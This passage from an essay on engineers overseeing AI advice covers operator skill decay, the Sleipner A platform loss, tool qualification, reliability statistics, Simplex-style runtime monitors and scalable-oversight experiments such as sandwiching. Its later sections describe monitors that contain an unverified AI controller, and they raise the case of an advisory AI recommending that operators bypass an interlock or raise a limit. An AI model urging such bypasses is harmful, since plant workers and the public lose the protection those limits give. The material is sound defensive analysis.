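where the hit rate is the share of faults he catches and z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For 50% the position is 0, and for 5% it is −1.645. An operator who catches half of the faults and raises false alarms in 5% of normal cases scores 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. If he becomes more cautious, he might catch 78.9% of the faults with 20% false alarms. His score would then be 0.803 − (−0.842), which is again 1.645. He is no more skilled than before, only quicker to raise the alarm. During an AI failure that may be a sensible policy, and it requires no training.

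With 100 faults and 100 normal cases, the score has a standard error of about 0.25. Only a large decline in one operator's score could be distinguished from chance, so the plant should also look at the average for all its operators.

Retraining people after the AI fails can be too late, as Gan and Gan show with invented figures. In their example, a team loses 10% of its skill each month, new training takes four months to help, and the plant needs a skill level of 1 throughout. The team must start at 1 / 0.9³ = 1.37, because a team that starts at 1 will have fallen to 0.73 by the fourth month. The loss would be smaller if working without the AI restored some of the skill.

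### What drills cost

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion is to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Some operators would probably welcome it. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Where that is impractical, she recommends simulators. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so operators also have to practise general strategies for working out what is wrong.

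Drills on a running plant carry a risk of their own. Suppose, with invented figures, that practised operators make a dangerous error once in 5,000 hours without AI and once in 10,000 hours with it. Fifty hours of live drills a year would then add

50 × (1/5,000 − 1/10,000) = 0.005 errors a year.

Suppose also that without drills they would make a dangerous error once in every 500 hours of an AI outage. In a 72-hour outage, the drills would prevent

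72 × (1/500 − 1/5,000) = 0.13 errors.

The drills are worth the risk if such an outage happens more than about once in 26 years. If such outages are rarer, the plant should practise on a simulator. The calculation leaves out that practised operators may also catch more of the AI's errors on ordinary days.

Drills can overstate how well operators work without AI. If managers announce a drill in advance, operators can study the state of the plant beforehand, which they could not do before a real failure. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring how well people oversee AI is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results to judge performance. Operators who fear for their jobs are likely to prepare for the drill and little else. Managers will learn more from drills if they use poor results to decide who needs training.

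### A different test for designers

The structural engineer may be losing the ability to recognise a bad design. A design firm would learn very little about this by switching off the AI, because she could wait until it is back or use an ordinary beam.

The firm could instead ask each engineer to solve a few problems a year without AI and then compare her solutions with the model's. Four one-day exercises would take less than 2% of her working year. A difference between the two solutions does not show which, if either, is wrong, since the model may have found a lighter beam. A specialist should therefore judge both without knowing which one is the model's. Some of the problems should also have known answers, such as problems about beams that have been tested to failure.

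Whether she listed all the loads, identified buckling as the main danger and arrived at a beam of roughly the right size matters more than whether she chose the same plate thickness. The firm should also compare her results with her earlier ones. If she spotted the risk of buckling in 2026 and overlooks it in 2029, she needs practice before she reviews another thin web.

These exercises cannot show whether she can check a design she could never have produced, such as the thin-webbed beam. To test that, the firm would have to plant errors in unfamiliar designs. New engineers should do their first exercises before they start using the model. Otherwise, if they do poorly in a later year, the firm will not know whether they have forgotten a skill or never learned it.

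## How engineers come to trust tools they cannot reproduce by hand

An engineer who spends a day working without the AI model as an exercise would still use her finite-element program. Few people would object, although nobody could do its work by hand. The program sets up an equation for each unknown movement in the structure and solves the equations together. The standard method takes about n³/3 multiplications for n equations. A small problem with 1,000 equations needs about 330 million multiplications, and a person who did one every ten seconds without a break would take about a century. Programs that predict how air flows over a wing, or coolant through a reactor, may solve millions of equations.

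A literal rule that engineers may use only results they can reproduce by hand would force them to give up much of the software behind modern aircraft, bridges and reactors. North Carolina's board avoids this problem by letting engineers reproduce a result with any software except AI. The board then needs a reason to treat AI differently, and the best candidate is how engineers justify their trust in older tools.

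### What supports trust in a simulation

A finite-element program solves equations that engineers knew before the program existed. The equations for a steel beam describe how the forces balance at every point and how the steel stretches in proportion to the load until it yields. An engineer can solve these equations by hand for a simple bar, so she understands what the program does with a complicated frame.

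She also needs to know that the program solves the equations correctly. Its developers run it on problems with known answers, and she can repeat those runs. She can then refine the mesh, using smaller pieces called elements, and see whether the answer settles. In *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, a coarse mesh gave a bending moment of 0.087 instead of the correct 0.260. The program had worked properly, but the elements were too large. The error fell below 5% only with 32 elements along each edge, which many practising engineers might consider excessive.

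Tan (2026) warns in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a program's correctness or formal qualification does not ensure that the engineer's simplifications suit the problem. If she treats a flexible support as rigid, even a perfect program will give her a wrong answer, because it will solve for a different structure.

Engineers learn how far to trust a simulation by comparing it with physical tests. In aerospace, they call a physics model "anchored" when its predictions match test results and they know the limits within which the match holds. Suppose an aerodynamic program came within 4% of wind-tunnel measurements of a wing at 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Engineers could rely on it to roughly that accuracy for similar wings at those speeds. At 95% of the speed of sound, they would know they were extrapolating.

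A rough hand calculation is another check. The engineer in the design case, for example, worked out her beam's bending moment from its load and span.

When an AI model gives her the answer, she can do the same hand calculation, but she lacks most of the other support. A language model has no short list of equations for her to inspect. Its developers rarely disclose all of its training data, so she cannot tell whether it includes anything like her thin web. It would help if the model warned her when it was extrapolating, but that requires a reliable measure of how far her question lies from what the model has learned, which is much harder to get than a speed reading.

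If an AI model only prepares the input for an engineer's usual finite-element program, she can still trust the program's arithmetic. But she has to check the input, including the mesh, which even an experienced team can get wrong when working without AI.

### The loss of Sleipner A

In 1991 Norwegian Contractors was building the base of a gas platform, Sleipner A, for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes the base as a concrete structure 110 metres high with 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to support the deck. The small triangular spaces between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with seawater, so the wall between a tricell and a dry shaft had to withstand the pressure of the seawater.

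On 23 August, the company lowered the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. A wall failed when the base was about 5 metres short of the planned depth. All 22 people on board escaped. The base sank within 18 minutes of the first bang, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991), and imploded on the way down. The structure was worth $180 million, and the total loss came to about $700 million.

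The designers had divided the base into 23,000 elements and analysed it with NASTRAN, a widely used finite-element program. Statoil's investigators found that in the area that failed, the calculated shear forces, which tend to make one part of a wall slide past the next, were only 53% of the correct values. That is an underestimate of 47%, the figure also given on a web page with an excerpt from the report by SINTEF, the research institute that advised the investigators. NAFEMS gives about 45%, and *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) gives 43%.

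Wackers, who interviewed several of the engineers, traces the error to a series of reasonable-looking decisions. The team had made the walls thinner to save weight, then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. To shorten them, the team filled in the sharp corners of each tricell with concrete. This reduced the number of elements along the wall from six to four, which nobody expected to matter. Some elements were also skewed by 13 or 26 degrees, but the team's handbook reported generally good results up to 45. When outside reviewers expressed concern about irregular elements, the team reconsidered them and corrected some, but left the ones in the tricells.

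A short hand calculation would have exposed the error. Water presses evenly on the wall, and by symmetry each end carries half of the force, so the shear at each end is

V = pL/2,

where p is the pressure and L the length of the wall. In NAFEMS's simplified tricell the wall is 5 metres long. Under 65 metres of water, the pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre, which gives a shear of 650 × 5 / 2 = 1,625 kilonewtons for each metre of the wall's height. A computer result at 53% of the correct value would have been about 860.

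NAFEMS also found that adding up the forces at the corners of the elements gave the correct shear, even with a coarse mesh. Adding up the stresses across the wall, another common method, could give a shear in the wrong direction.

The engineers did make manual checks, but only at the locations the software flagged as critical after testing several thousand of them under several hundred load combinations. The software underestimated the shear forces and overestimated the wall's strength, so it never flagged the ends of the tricell walls. A reviewer who checks only the parts of a design that an AI model marks as uncertain could miss errors in the same way.

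### What hand calculation could and could not do

Knowing the correct shear might not have saved the platform. The wall was supposed to withstand 70 metres of water with a safety factor of 1.5, which means holding to 105 metres, but it failed at about 65. The engineers' design rules for concrete predicted that it would hold to 120 metres, because the rules overestimated how much compression along the wall adds to its shear strength. An engineer who put the correct shear into those rules would apparently still have approved the wall, unless the large discrepancy with the computer's result had made her look more closely. Statoil's investigators likewise concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

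Finding this second error required experiments. Collins and Vecchio, at the University of Toronto, had a program based on years of reinforced concrete tests, and it predicted failure at 62 metres. *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Draugen Industriminne, 2018) reports that Norwegian Contractors also tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the cause.

Hand calculation played a larger part afterwards. Lost gas production was worth perhaps $1 million a day, and finding every flaw in the design software would have taken too long. Collins and colleagues report that engineers designed the replacement with the slide-rule methods they had used for the first platforms of this type, 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results were ready, they had designed the whole structure by hand and most of it had been built. Wackers gives hand calculation a smaller role. In his account, the replacement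 largely followed the original design, with thicker walls and better corners, and engineers checked the computer analysis by hand.

Collins and colleagues conclude that engineers can always obtain most of the important figures by fairly simple hand calculations, and should always do so. Norwegian Contractors could follow that advice because people still knew the old methods. Ivar (1997), writing for SINTEF, called for more teaching of basic structural mechanics and for automatic warnings in commercial software. All of this supports requiring engineers to be able to estimate the main quantities, but it gives little support for requiring them to reproduce the full result, since nobody needed to recalculate 23,000 elements to see that the shear was wrong.

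### Tool qualification

The company's formal quality checks did not detect the Sleipner error. In aviation, car-making and process control, safety standards also require engineers to examine the tools they use to develop software and electronics. How much evidence they need depends on how much harm an error in the tool could do and how likely somebody would be to catch it.

| Standard | Where it applies | How engineers classify a tool |
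|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | Aircraft software | Could the tool put an error into the software, or only fail to find one? How dangerous would a failure of that software be? There are five levels. |
| ISO 26262 | Electronics and software in road vehicles | Could an error in the tool lead to a breach of a safety requirement? How confident is the firm that it would prevent or detect the error? There are three levels. |
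| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems, including those in chemical plants | T1 tools, such as text editors, cannot affect the safety software. T2 tools, such as test programs, could miss a fault. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce part of the software. |

None of these standards covers the steel beam, but they would apply if an AI model wrote control software for a car's brakes. An error by the model could clearly be dangerous, so the model's level under ISO 26262 would depend on how confident the firm is that it would catch the error. If the firm is highly confident, the model falls into the lowest level and needs no qualification. If the firm has little confidence, or does not know, the model falls into the highest level.

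This gives the firm a reason to overstate how good its reviewers are. A firm that wants the lowest level should have to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, or have a simple, well-tested program check the code.

If the firm cannot rely on detection, it must qualify the model. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for faults, sets out what DO-330 requires. The firm must specify what the tool does and the limits of its coverage, plan how to verify it, report and resolve faults, and ensure that engineers use only the qualified version.

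A general language model causes problems at every step. People can ask it anything, so a specification such as "gives correct engineering advice" is too broad to test. Engineers can trace a compiler fault to particular lines of code and work out which programs it has affected, but when a developer retrains a language model to correct a mistake about buckling, nobody can be sure which other answers have changed. The supplier may also replace the model at any time. The survey describes acute tension over updates even for conventional research software, because each release that changes the software's capabilities may need qualifying again.

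The firm can reduce these problems by running a fixed version on its own computers and giving it one narrow task, but it cannot buy a model already certified as safe for engineering in general. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It judges software by its function in a particular aircraft, because code that is harmless in one place may be deadly in another.

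### New work on qualifying AI

Tan proposes assessing each piece of work separately and, where a reliable check exists, qualifying the check instead of the model. His case study divided the structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, into 17 pieces. An AI model wrote a program that produced the spar's geometry, and it passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Established software then calculated the stresses. The figures looked favourable, but there was not enough evidence that they had settled as the mesh became finer, so the procedure withheld a pass and referred the decision to an engineer.

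If Norwegian Contractors had applied that rule to the tricells, the analysis would probably not have passed. But the case study is a single example that Tan ran himself, and he does not claim that it shows the spar is safe.

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) compares uses of language models with traditional engineering automation. It classifies each use by how independently the model acts, how much its output affects the system, and how easily people can observe that output. This is close to the reasoning in the older standards, with the model's independence added as a factor.

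*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, already covers AI that helps to design safety functions. The two bodies are now drafting a technical specification, TS 22440, whose stated scope includes using AI to "design, develop and verify" such functions. It will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. Until ISO and IEC finish the specification, firms have to argue from standards written for conventional tools.

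### How long a clean record has to be

If engineers cannot inspect how a tool works, they may still trust it because it has always been right. Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each case, and that the cases are independent. The chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record makes p implausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

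p ≈ 3/n,

which is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. This is the source of the earlier figure of about 3,000 clean cases for a failure rate of 0.1%. Tan gives the exact number as 2,995, and a single failure along the way raises it to about 4,700.

Before Sleipner A, Norwegian Contractors had built 11 bases of its type and lost none. But by the same arithmetic, 11 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%. That record was also only partly relevant to Sleipner A. According to Wackers, it was the first of these bases for which the company did the overall structural analysis itself, and the company used NASTRAN because the program for the earlier bases was going out of use.

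For the most dangerous systems, nobody can collect a long enough record of failure-free operation. Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) both concluded that testing cannot establish reliability this high.

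Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning also shows how little a short record proves. If someone starts with no idea of the failure rate, and treats every rate as equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without a failure the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If its operating record is the only evidence, a system that has run for a year without failure has only an even chance of running another year without one. To be 99.9% confident about the next year, its owners would need a record of 999 years without failure.

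Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers establish the correctness of aircraft software mainly through code review, automated analysis and testing, all of which draw on a detailed understanding of how the software works. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of this process. The accidents involving software came from wrong requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Engineers do not have this understanding of a language model, so they can only test it from the outside. Bloomfield and Rushby think this gives very low confidence. They argue that more effort with the same methods will not solve the problem, and that a critical system needs a different design, for example one with a separate runtime monitor.

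Most engineering advice does not have to be right a billion times in a row. But if ordinary beams are dangerous once in 100,000 cases (the invented figure used earlier), a firm would need 300,000 results with no dangerous beams to show that a model's unusual beams are as safe, and somebody would have to establish the right answer in each case.

### Why the count goes back to zero

Tan stresses that a statistical guarantee applies to one version of a model and one defined population of cases. After a significant change in either, the firm has to start again. Suppose a plant collects ten cases a day and its supplier replaces the model every 90 days. The engineers will have at most 900 cases per version, so even a perfect record can't support a claim that the error rate is below one in 300. They could carry some confidence over if they knew the new version was at least as good on every kind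 of problem, but a supplier's claim that the new version is better on average doesn't establish this.

A new kind of problem, such as the disturbance in the operating case, has the same effect as a new version. Tan goes further and rules out statistical guarantees for one-off decisions, because they have no population of similar cases to sample from. A firm that orders one thin-webbed beam needs a check on that beam, because the model's record cannot justify it, however long that record is.

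Published benchmarks are a poor substitute for the firm's own record. The studies of AI-generated drawings that Tan reviews mostly measure whether the model's program runs and whether the shapes are correct, not whether anyone should build the part. Even a perfect score on a 200-problem benchmark could not show that a model's failure rate is below 1.5%, and the models scored far below perfect on the risk ratings in *SAFARI*.

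METR's estimates show that the length of task an AI model can complete falls sharply as the required reliability rises. In May 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The 80% horizon is much shorter. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, METR first estimated horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

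METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to a 99% success rate would give a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable, because it lies far outside the range the estimates can support, and some failures on easy tasks may be caused by flaws in the test. But an engineer who reads that a model can do two days' work should remember that the claim allows it to fail half the time on tasks of that length.

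### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers think people can be justified in trusting a method they cannot follow. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek defend this view for computer simulations. They accept that no human can follow every step of a large simulation, but argue that its results deserve trust if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning it usually gives correct results. Their theory, computational reliabilism, builds on work by Alvin Goldman, whose ways for a novice to choose between experts came up earlier.

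Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the result survives changes in the assumptions
- a history of successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts who build and use the simulation

An engineer can look for similar evidence about an AI model, for example by rephrasing her question several times and checking whether the recommended thickness changes. If it does, she has a reason to distrust the model, but consistent answers may all contain the same mistake.

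Critics of reliabilism doubt that reliability alone justifies a belief. In a well-known example from 1980, the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thinks the belief is still irrational because, from Norman's point of view, it is no better than a guess. An engineer is in much the same position if she accepts the thin web from a model whose excellent record she has never looked at. Durán and Formanek's four sources would give her the reasons that Norman lacks, but someone has to gather and understand that evidence, so human knowledge is still required, though of a different kind.

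*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) develops another objection, that any process belongs to many types, each with its own reliability. To use invented figures, the model might be right in 98% of its answers to engineering questions and 85% of its buckling calculations, but have no record on webs as thin as this one. Reliabilism does not determine which figure should decide whether the engineer may trust it. The same question arises for finite-element programs, but their equations and anchoring tests help engineers judge which problems are alike. A language model may be less reliable on one of two buckling problems that look alike to an engineer.

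## Automatic limits that hold whether or not anyone understands the advice

Engineers often cannot tell how reliable an AI model is on an unfamiliar problem, but in a running plant they can limit the harm its mistakes do. They set a boundary, such as a maximum temperature, and let the AI or the operator run the process in any way that stays inside it. If the process gets too close to the boundary, a simple device takes over, whether or not the operator understands the AI's advice.

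### Sha's Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general version of this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation he supervised, presents it as a way of combining two controllers so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which runs the system well but which nobody can prove to be always right
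- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers have verified can keep the system safe from a known range of states
- a monitor, which checks each command from the complex controller before it takes effect

The monitor needs a rule for when to switch to the simple controller. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) points out that the monitor doesn't need to know whether a command is correct, which may be impossible to determine. It only has to work out what state the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the monitor allows the command, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it and the simple controller takes over. The switch therefore has to happen while the system is still safe.

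Engineers can then leave the complex controller unverified, but they must verify that its faults cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller. They must also verify that the simple controller will act in time and work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed could occur.

Sha counts people among the components that nobody can verify. For example, a patient recovering from surgery may press a button to get more morphine from a pump, and the pump has to be safe even if the patient uses it unwisely. The same reasoning applies to an operator who follows an AI's advice without understanding it.

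Adding more complex controllers is a poor substitute for a simple, reliable core that protects the critical functions. According to Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a presentation of Sha's 2001 article, splitting the development effort among several different versions can make a system either more or less reliable.

### A limit for a tank

Suppose that an AI model decides how fast to fill a tank that overflows at 6 metres. The feed can raise the level by at most 0.2 metres a minute, and the feed valve takes two minutes to close. The engineers add a margin of one minute. The monitor closes the valve when

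(6 − L) / r ≤ 2 + 1 minutes,

where L is the level in metres and r is how fast it is rising. At the full rate, this happens at 5.4 metres. Even if the feed kept running at full rate until the valve was shut, the level would stop at 5.8.

| Level | Rate the AI requests | Time to overflow | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 0.20 m/min | 10 minutes | Allows it |
| 5.4 m | 0.20 m/min | 3 minutes | Closes the valve |
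| 5.7 m | 0.05 m/min | 6 minutes | Allows it |
| 5.7 m | 0.20 m/min | 1.5 minutes | Rejects it and closes the valve |

Checking each request lets the AI use more of the tank, because it is allowed to fill above 5.4 metres if it does so slowly. But if a fault opened the feed fully at 5.7 metres, the level would reach 6.1 metres before the valve closed. A fixed limit of 5.4 metres would prevent that, but would leave some of the tank unused.

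The monitor also has to read the level often. If it read the level once a minute, the level could be just under 5.4 metres at one reading and almost 5.6 at the next, and closing the valve would then use up the whole margin.

The engineers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. If that happened as soon as the level dropped below 5.4 metres, the valve might open and close repeatedly, so they could wait until the level falls to 5 metres. Wintz, Sanfelice and Hespanha, in *Global Asymptotic Stability of Nonlinear Systems*, similarly use two adjustable thresholds to switch between a controller with a mathematical proof of stability and one without.

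### A limit for the chemical vessel

In the operating case, a limit on temperature alone would act too late, because unreacted material can keep heating the vessel after the feed stops. In the invented figures used earlier, each unreacted kilogram can add 0.04 °C, and the safe limit is 130 °C.

The device should therefore stop the feed while

temperature + 0.04 × unreacted kilograms

is still below 130. At 95 °C, that allows just under 875 kg. Nobody can read the amount of unreacted material off a gauge, so the device would have to estimate it from the feed and the heat that the cooling has removed, and it would need a margin for errors in that estimate.

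With this device in place, the operator could safely try either the AI's advice or his own instinct, as far as the main reaction is concerned. The pressure would need a separate limit. His instinct may be more dangerous than the advice, because extra cooling can slow the reaction and let unreacted material build up while the falling temperature makes everything look better. The device would stop the feed before the amount became dangerous.

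### Plants and aircraft that use such limits

Chemical plants already have devices of this kind. A safety-instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Plants also use interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.

The control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR relied on such protections when they let an AI run part of a plant in Japan for 35 days in early 2022. The AI used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the highest score, and was not a language model. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the AI controlled a distillation column separating two substances with similar boiling points. Operators had been setting the valves by hand because conventional control could not cope with sudden changes in the weather.

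The AI first learned on a simulator of the plant. The companies then checked its decisions against past operating data, including what it did when problems occurred, and against live data. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. They connected it to the plant only after these checks, leaving the existing interlocks in place and preparing a response in case it malfunctioned.

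The companies say the column ran for 840 hours with essentially no human intervention and that all its products met required standards. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in total. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control, and that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it.

The companies reported these results themselves and did not say how often the interlocks had to act. The trial is good evidence that the AI could run the column, but weak evidence that the limits would have contained a bad controller. The reproduction rule would also have allowed the trial, since experienced operators had done the same job by hand and had approved the AI's instructions. ENEOS Materials cites the retirement of such operators as one reason for its interest in AI. Once they have left, the plant may have nobody who can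 check the AI's instructions in this way.

A larger installation followed in 2025 at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's own safety and interlock functions remained fully intact. In early results, the installation used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less power, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). Operators also intervene much less. Yokogawa made AI functions a standard part of the control system used in both installations with a version that went on sale on 19 November 2026, according to its announcement *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

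In aviation, engineers call the approach run-time assurance, and ASTM standard F3269 sets out a method for it. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes run-time assurance as an alternative to proving during design that a complex function is safe.

The Boeing 777 used the same principle long before that standard. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control rules developed for the Boeing 747. Sha calls these rules simple, reliable and well understood after more than 25 years of use. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

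### What the operator no longer has to know

A runtime monitor detects when the process is heading for danger, not whether the advice is wrong. That may be enough for safety, but bad advice can still spoil a batch without bringing the process near its safety limits.

If the simple controller can also bring the plant to a safe state, the operator does not have to take over when the AI fails, and the case for the reproduction rule becomes much weaker.

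Whoever sets an automatic limit must still understand the hazard. The person who chose 5.4 metres for the tank had to know the fastest possible inflow and how long the valve takes to close. The process engineer who sets the limit for the vessel has to know how much heat the reaction releases and whether the contents decompose below 130 °C. Neither needs to know the best way to run the process or what is causing today's disturbance. A reasonable replacement for the reproduction rule would require the people who set the limits to be able to derive them without AI, but would let operators follow advice they could not have worked out themselves.

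Setting limits can require little detail. Bloomfield and Rushby note that nuclear plants define a safe region by pressure, temperature, coolant flow and neutron flux, without detailed sensing of the core. But they also consider good safety requirements extremely difficult to write, and hazard analysis even harder. The rule would therefore apply to fewer people but to some of the hardest work, which AI models working alone have so far done poorly.

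### When the limits do not protect anyone

A tank is safe with its feed valve closed, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its simple fallback controller must be able to fly it. Verifying that controller takes far more work than verifying a valve. If the designers make the crew the fallback instead, as happened when the automation on Air France Flight 447 disconnected, safety depends on how well the pilots have practiced flying manually.

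If the tank's level gauge sticks at 4 metres, a monitor that relies on the same gauge as the AI will let it keep filling the tank. A separate float switch would still work. Wrong assumptions are harder to guard against because they can affect even independent equipment. If wear has doubled the valve's closing time to four minutes, the level will reach 6.2 metres even though the monitor acts at 5.4 metres as planned. The plant therefore has to keep testing the valve as well as the monitor.

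A limit also protects only against hazards that somebody thought of. Keeping the level in the tank below 5.4 metres won't prevent a reaction with the tank's contents if the wrong chemical is delivered.

People can also switch the protection off, as the operators did at Three Mile Island. An AI that can only move valves cannot switch it off, but one that advises in words could recommend bypassing an interlock or raising a limit. Operators should therefore not be able to do either during a disturbance without someone else's approval.

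The engineer in the design case has no monitor, because her beam exists only on paper. Sensors in the finished building might detect slow sagging, but a thin web can buckle with little warning. She can use a related idea from Sha. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complex to verify. A simple checker confirms that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slower, verified program does the sorting. The engineer could likewise set a deadline for confirming that the thin web is stable and use an ordinary beam if she misses it. Unlike checking a sorted list, however, checking her beam is the difficult part of the task.

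### Keeping AI out of safety functions

Based on these arrangements, Winther and Fredriksen propose a general policy that engineers use AI to make a system work better and leave safety to conventional equipment wherever they can. Engineers then don't have to prove that the AI is safe. They can choose the most capable model available and even let it keep learning, because the safety argument treats it as a black box.

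The policy is easiest to follow where a plant already has an independent safety system. The engineers then have to show that the AI cannot interfere with it. Winther and Fredriksen also recommend a monitor that returns control to the old controller before the AI triggers the safety system, mainly to avoid needless shutdowns. Where safety depends on the old controller itself, the engineers have to prove more:

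1. The monitor detects trouble and hands over before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can then keep the system safe.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old controller to fail.

Whether they can do so depends largely on how quickly the process changes.

The extra shutdowns are a safety problem too, although Winther and Fredriksen treat them only as a reliability problem. Suppose, as before, that one shutdown in 100 goes badly wrong. If the old controller triggered a shutdown once every 20 years, there would be one bad shutdown every 2,000 years. An AI that triggered one every year would raise this to one every 100 years, even with the safety system unchanged.

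The policy can also rule out equipment that would save lives. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that cars could stay in lane by following a cable under the road and avoid collisions with radar and simple rules. Few roads have such a cable, and simple rules may miss dangers that a camera with AI can recognise. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving, and that a cautious monitor may discard AI decisions that are better than a conventional controller's.

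A compromise is to let the AI trigger a shutdown but never prevent one. It could then act on patterns that no simple limit covers, while the simple limits continued to work without it. Its false alarms would cause extra shutdowns, so the plant's operators would first have to show that the AI prevents more accidents than those shutdowns cause.

It can also be hard to tell whether an AI is outside a safety function. In July, Emerson (2026) launched AI agents for power and water plants that only make recommendations, and it says operators "always retain command". One agent ranks and summarises alarms when hundreds arrive at once. If a plant's safety case relies on an operator responding to a particular alarm, and the agent ranks that alarm near the bottom, the AI has affected a safety function without controlling anything.

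The same is true of AI that supports safety work before a plant starts up. A model that drafts the hazard analysis doesn't operate any valves, but if it leaves out the case where the stirrer stops and nobody adds it, the engineers may not install a device that shuts off the feed when that happens. A plant that wants to keep AI out of its safety functions therefore has to control both how its engineers use AI to choose the limits and what the AI can do once the plant is running.

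## Using other AI systems to help a person check

The engineer in the design case has no automatic limit to protect her, but she could ask another AI model to help her examine the beam. Researchers call this scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work beyond their own ability. It directly addresses premise 3, because a reviewer who could not have solved the problem may still catch an error with help.

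### How researchers test the help

To test whether AI help improves a review, researchers need questions that the reviewers cannot answer reliably but somebody else can. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a test in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts work with the model but get no help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end.

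*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version that used answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered specialised exam questions, and questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could chat with a language model that was often wrong.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
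| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result by the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On the exam questions, the help raised non-experts' scores from 57.2 to 75.4, closing 55% of the gap to the experts' 90.0. Participants scored higher than the model by asking it about each possible answer in a fresh conversation, to see whether it contradicted itself, and by asking for quotations they could look up in the story. The engineer could likewise ask why the web is stable in one conversation and why it will buckle in another, and request the clause in the standard that supports each claim.

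These results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues excluded two others who did too well unaided to count as non-experts. Unlike an engineer reviewing a new design, the participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked.

### A critic that points to flaws

The engineer could give a second model the specification, the drawings and the stability calculation, ask it for specific faults, and then check each alleged fault herself. One alleged fault might be that the calculation ignores dents of several millimetres, which the manufacturing tolerances allow. Even if she had not thought of this, she could look up the tolerance and check.

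AI critics have helped people with other kinds of work. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries of texts when they had AI help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later model, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

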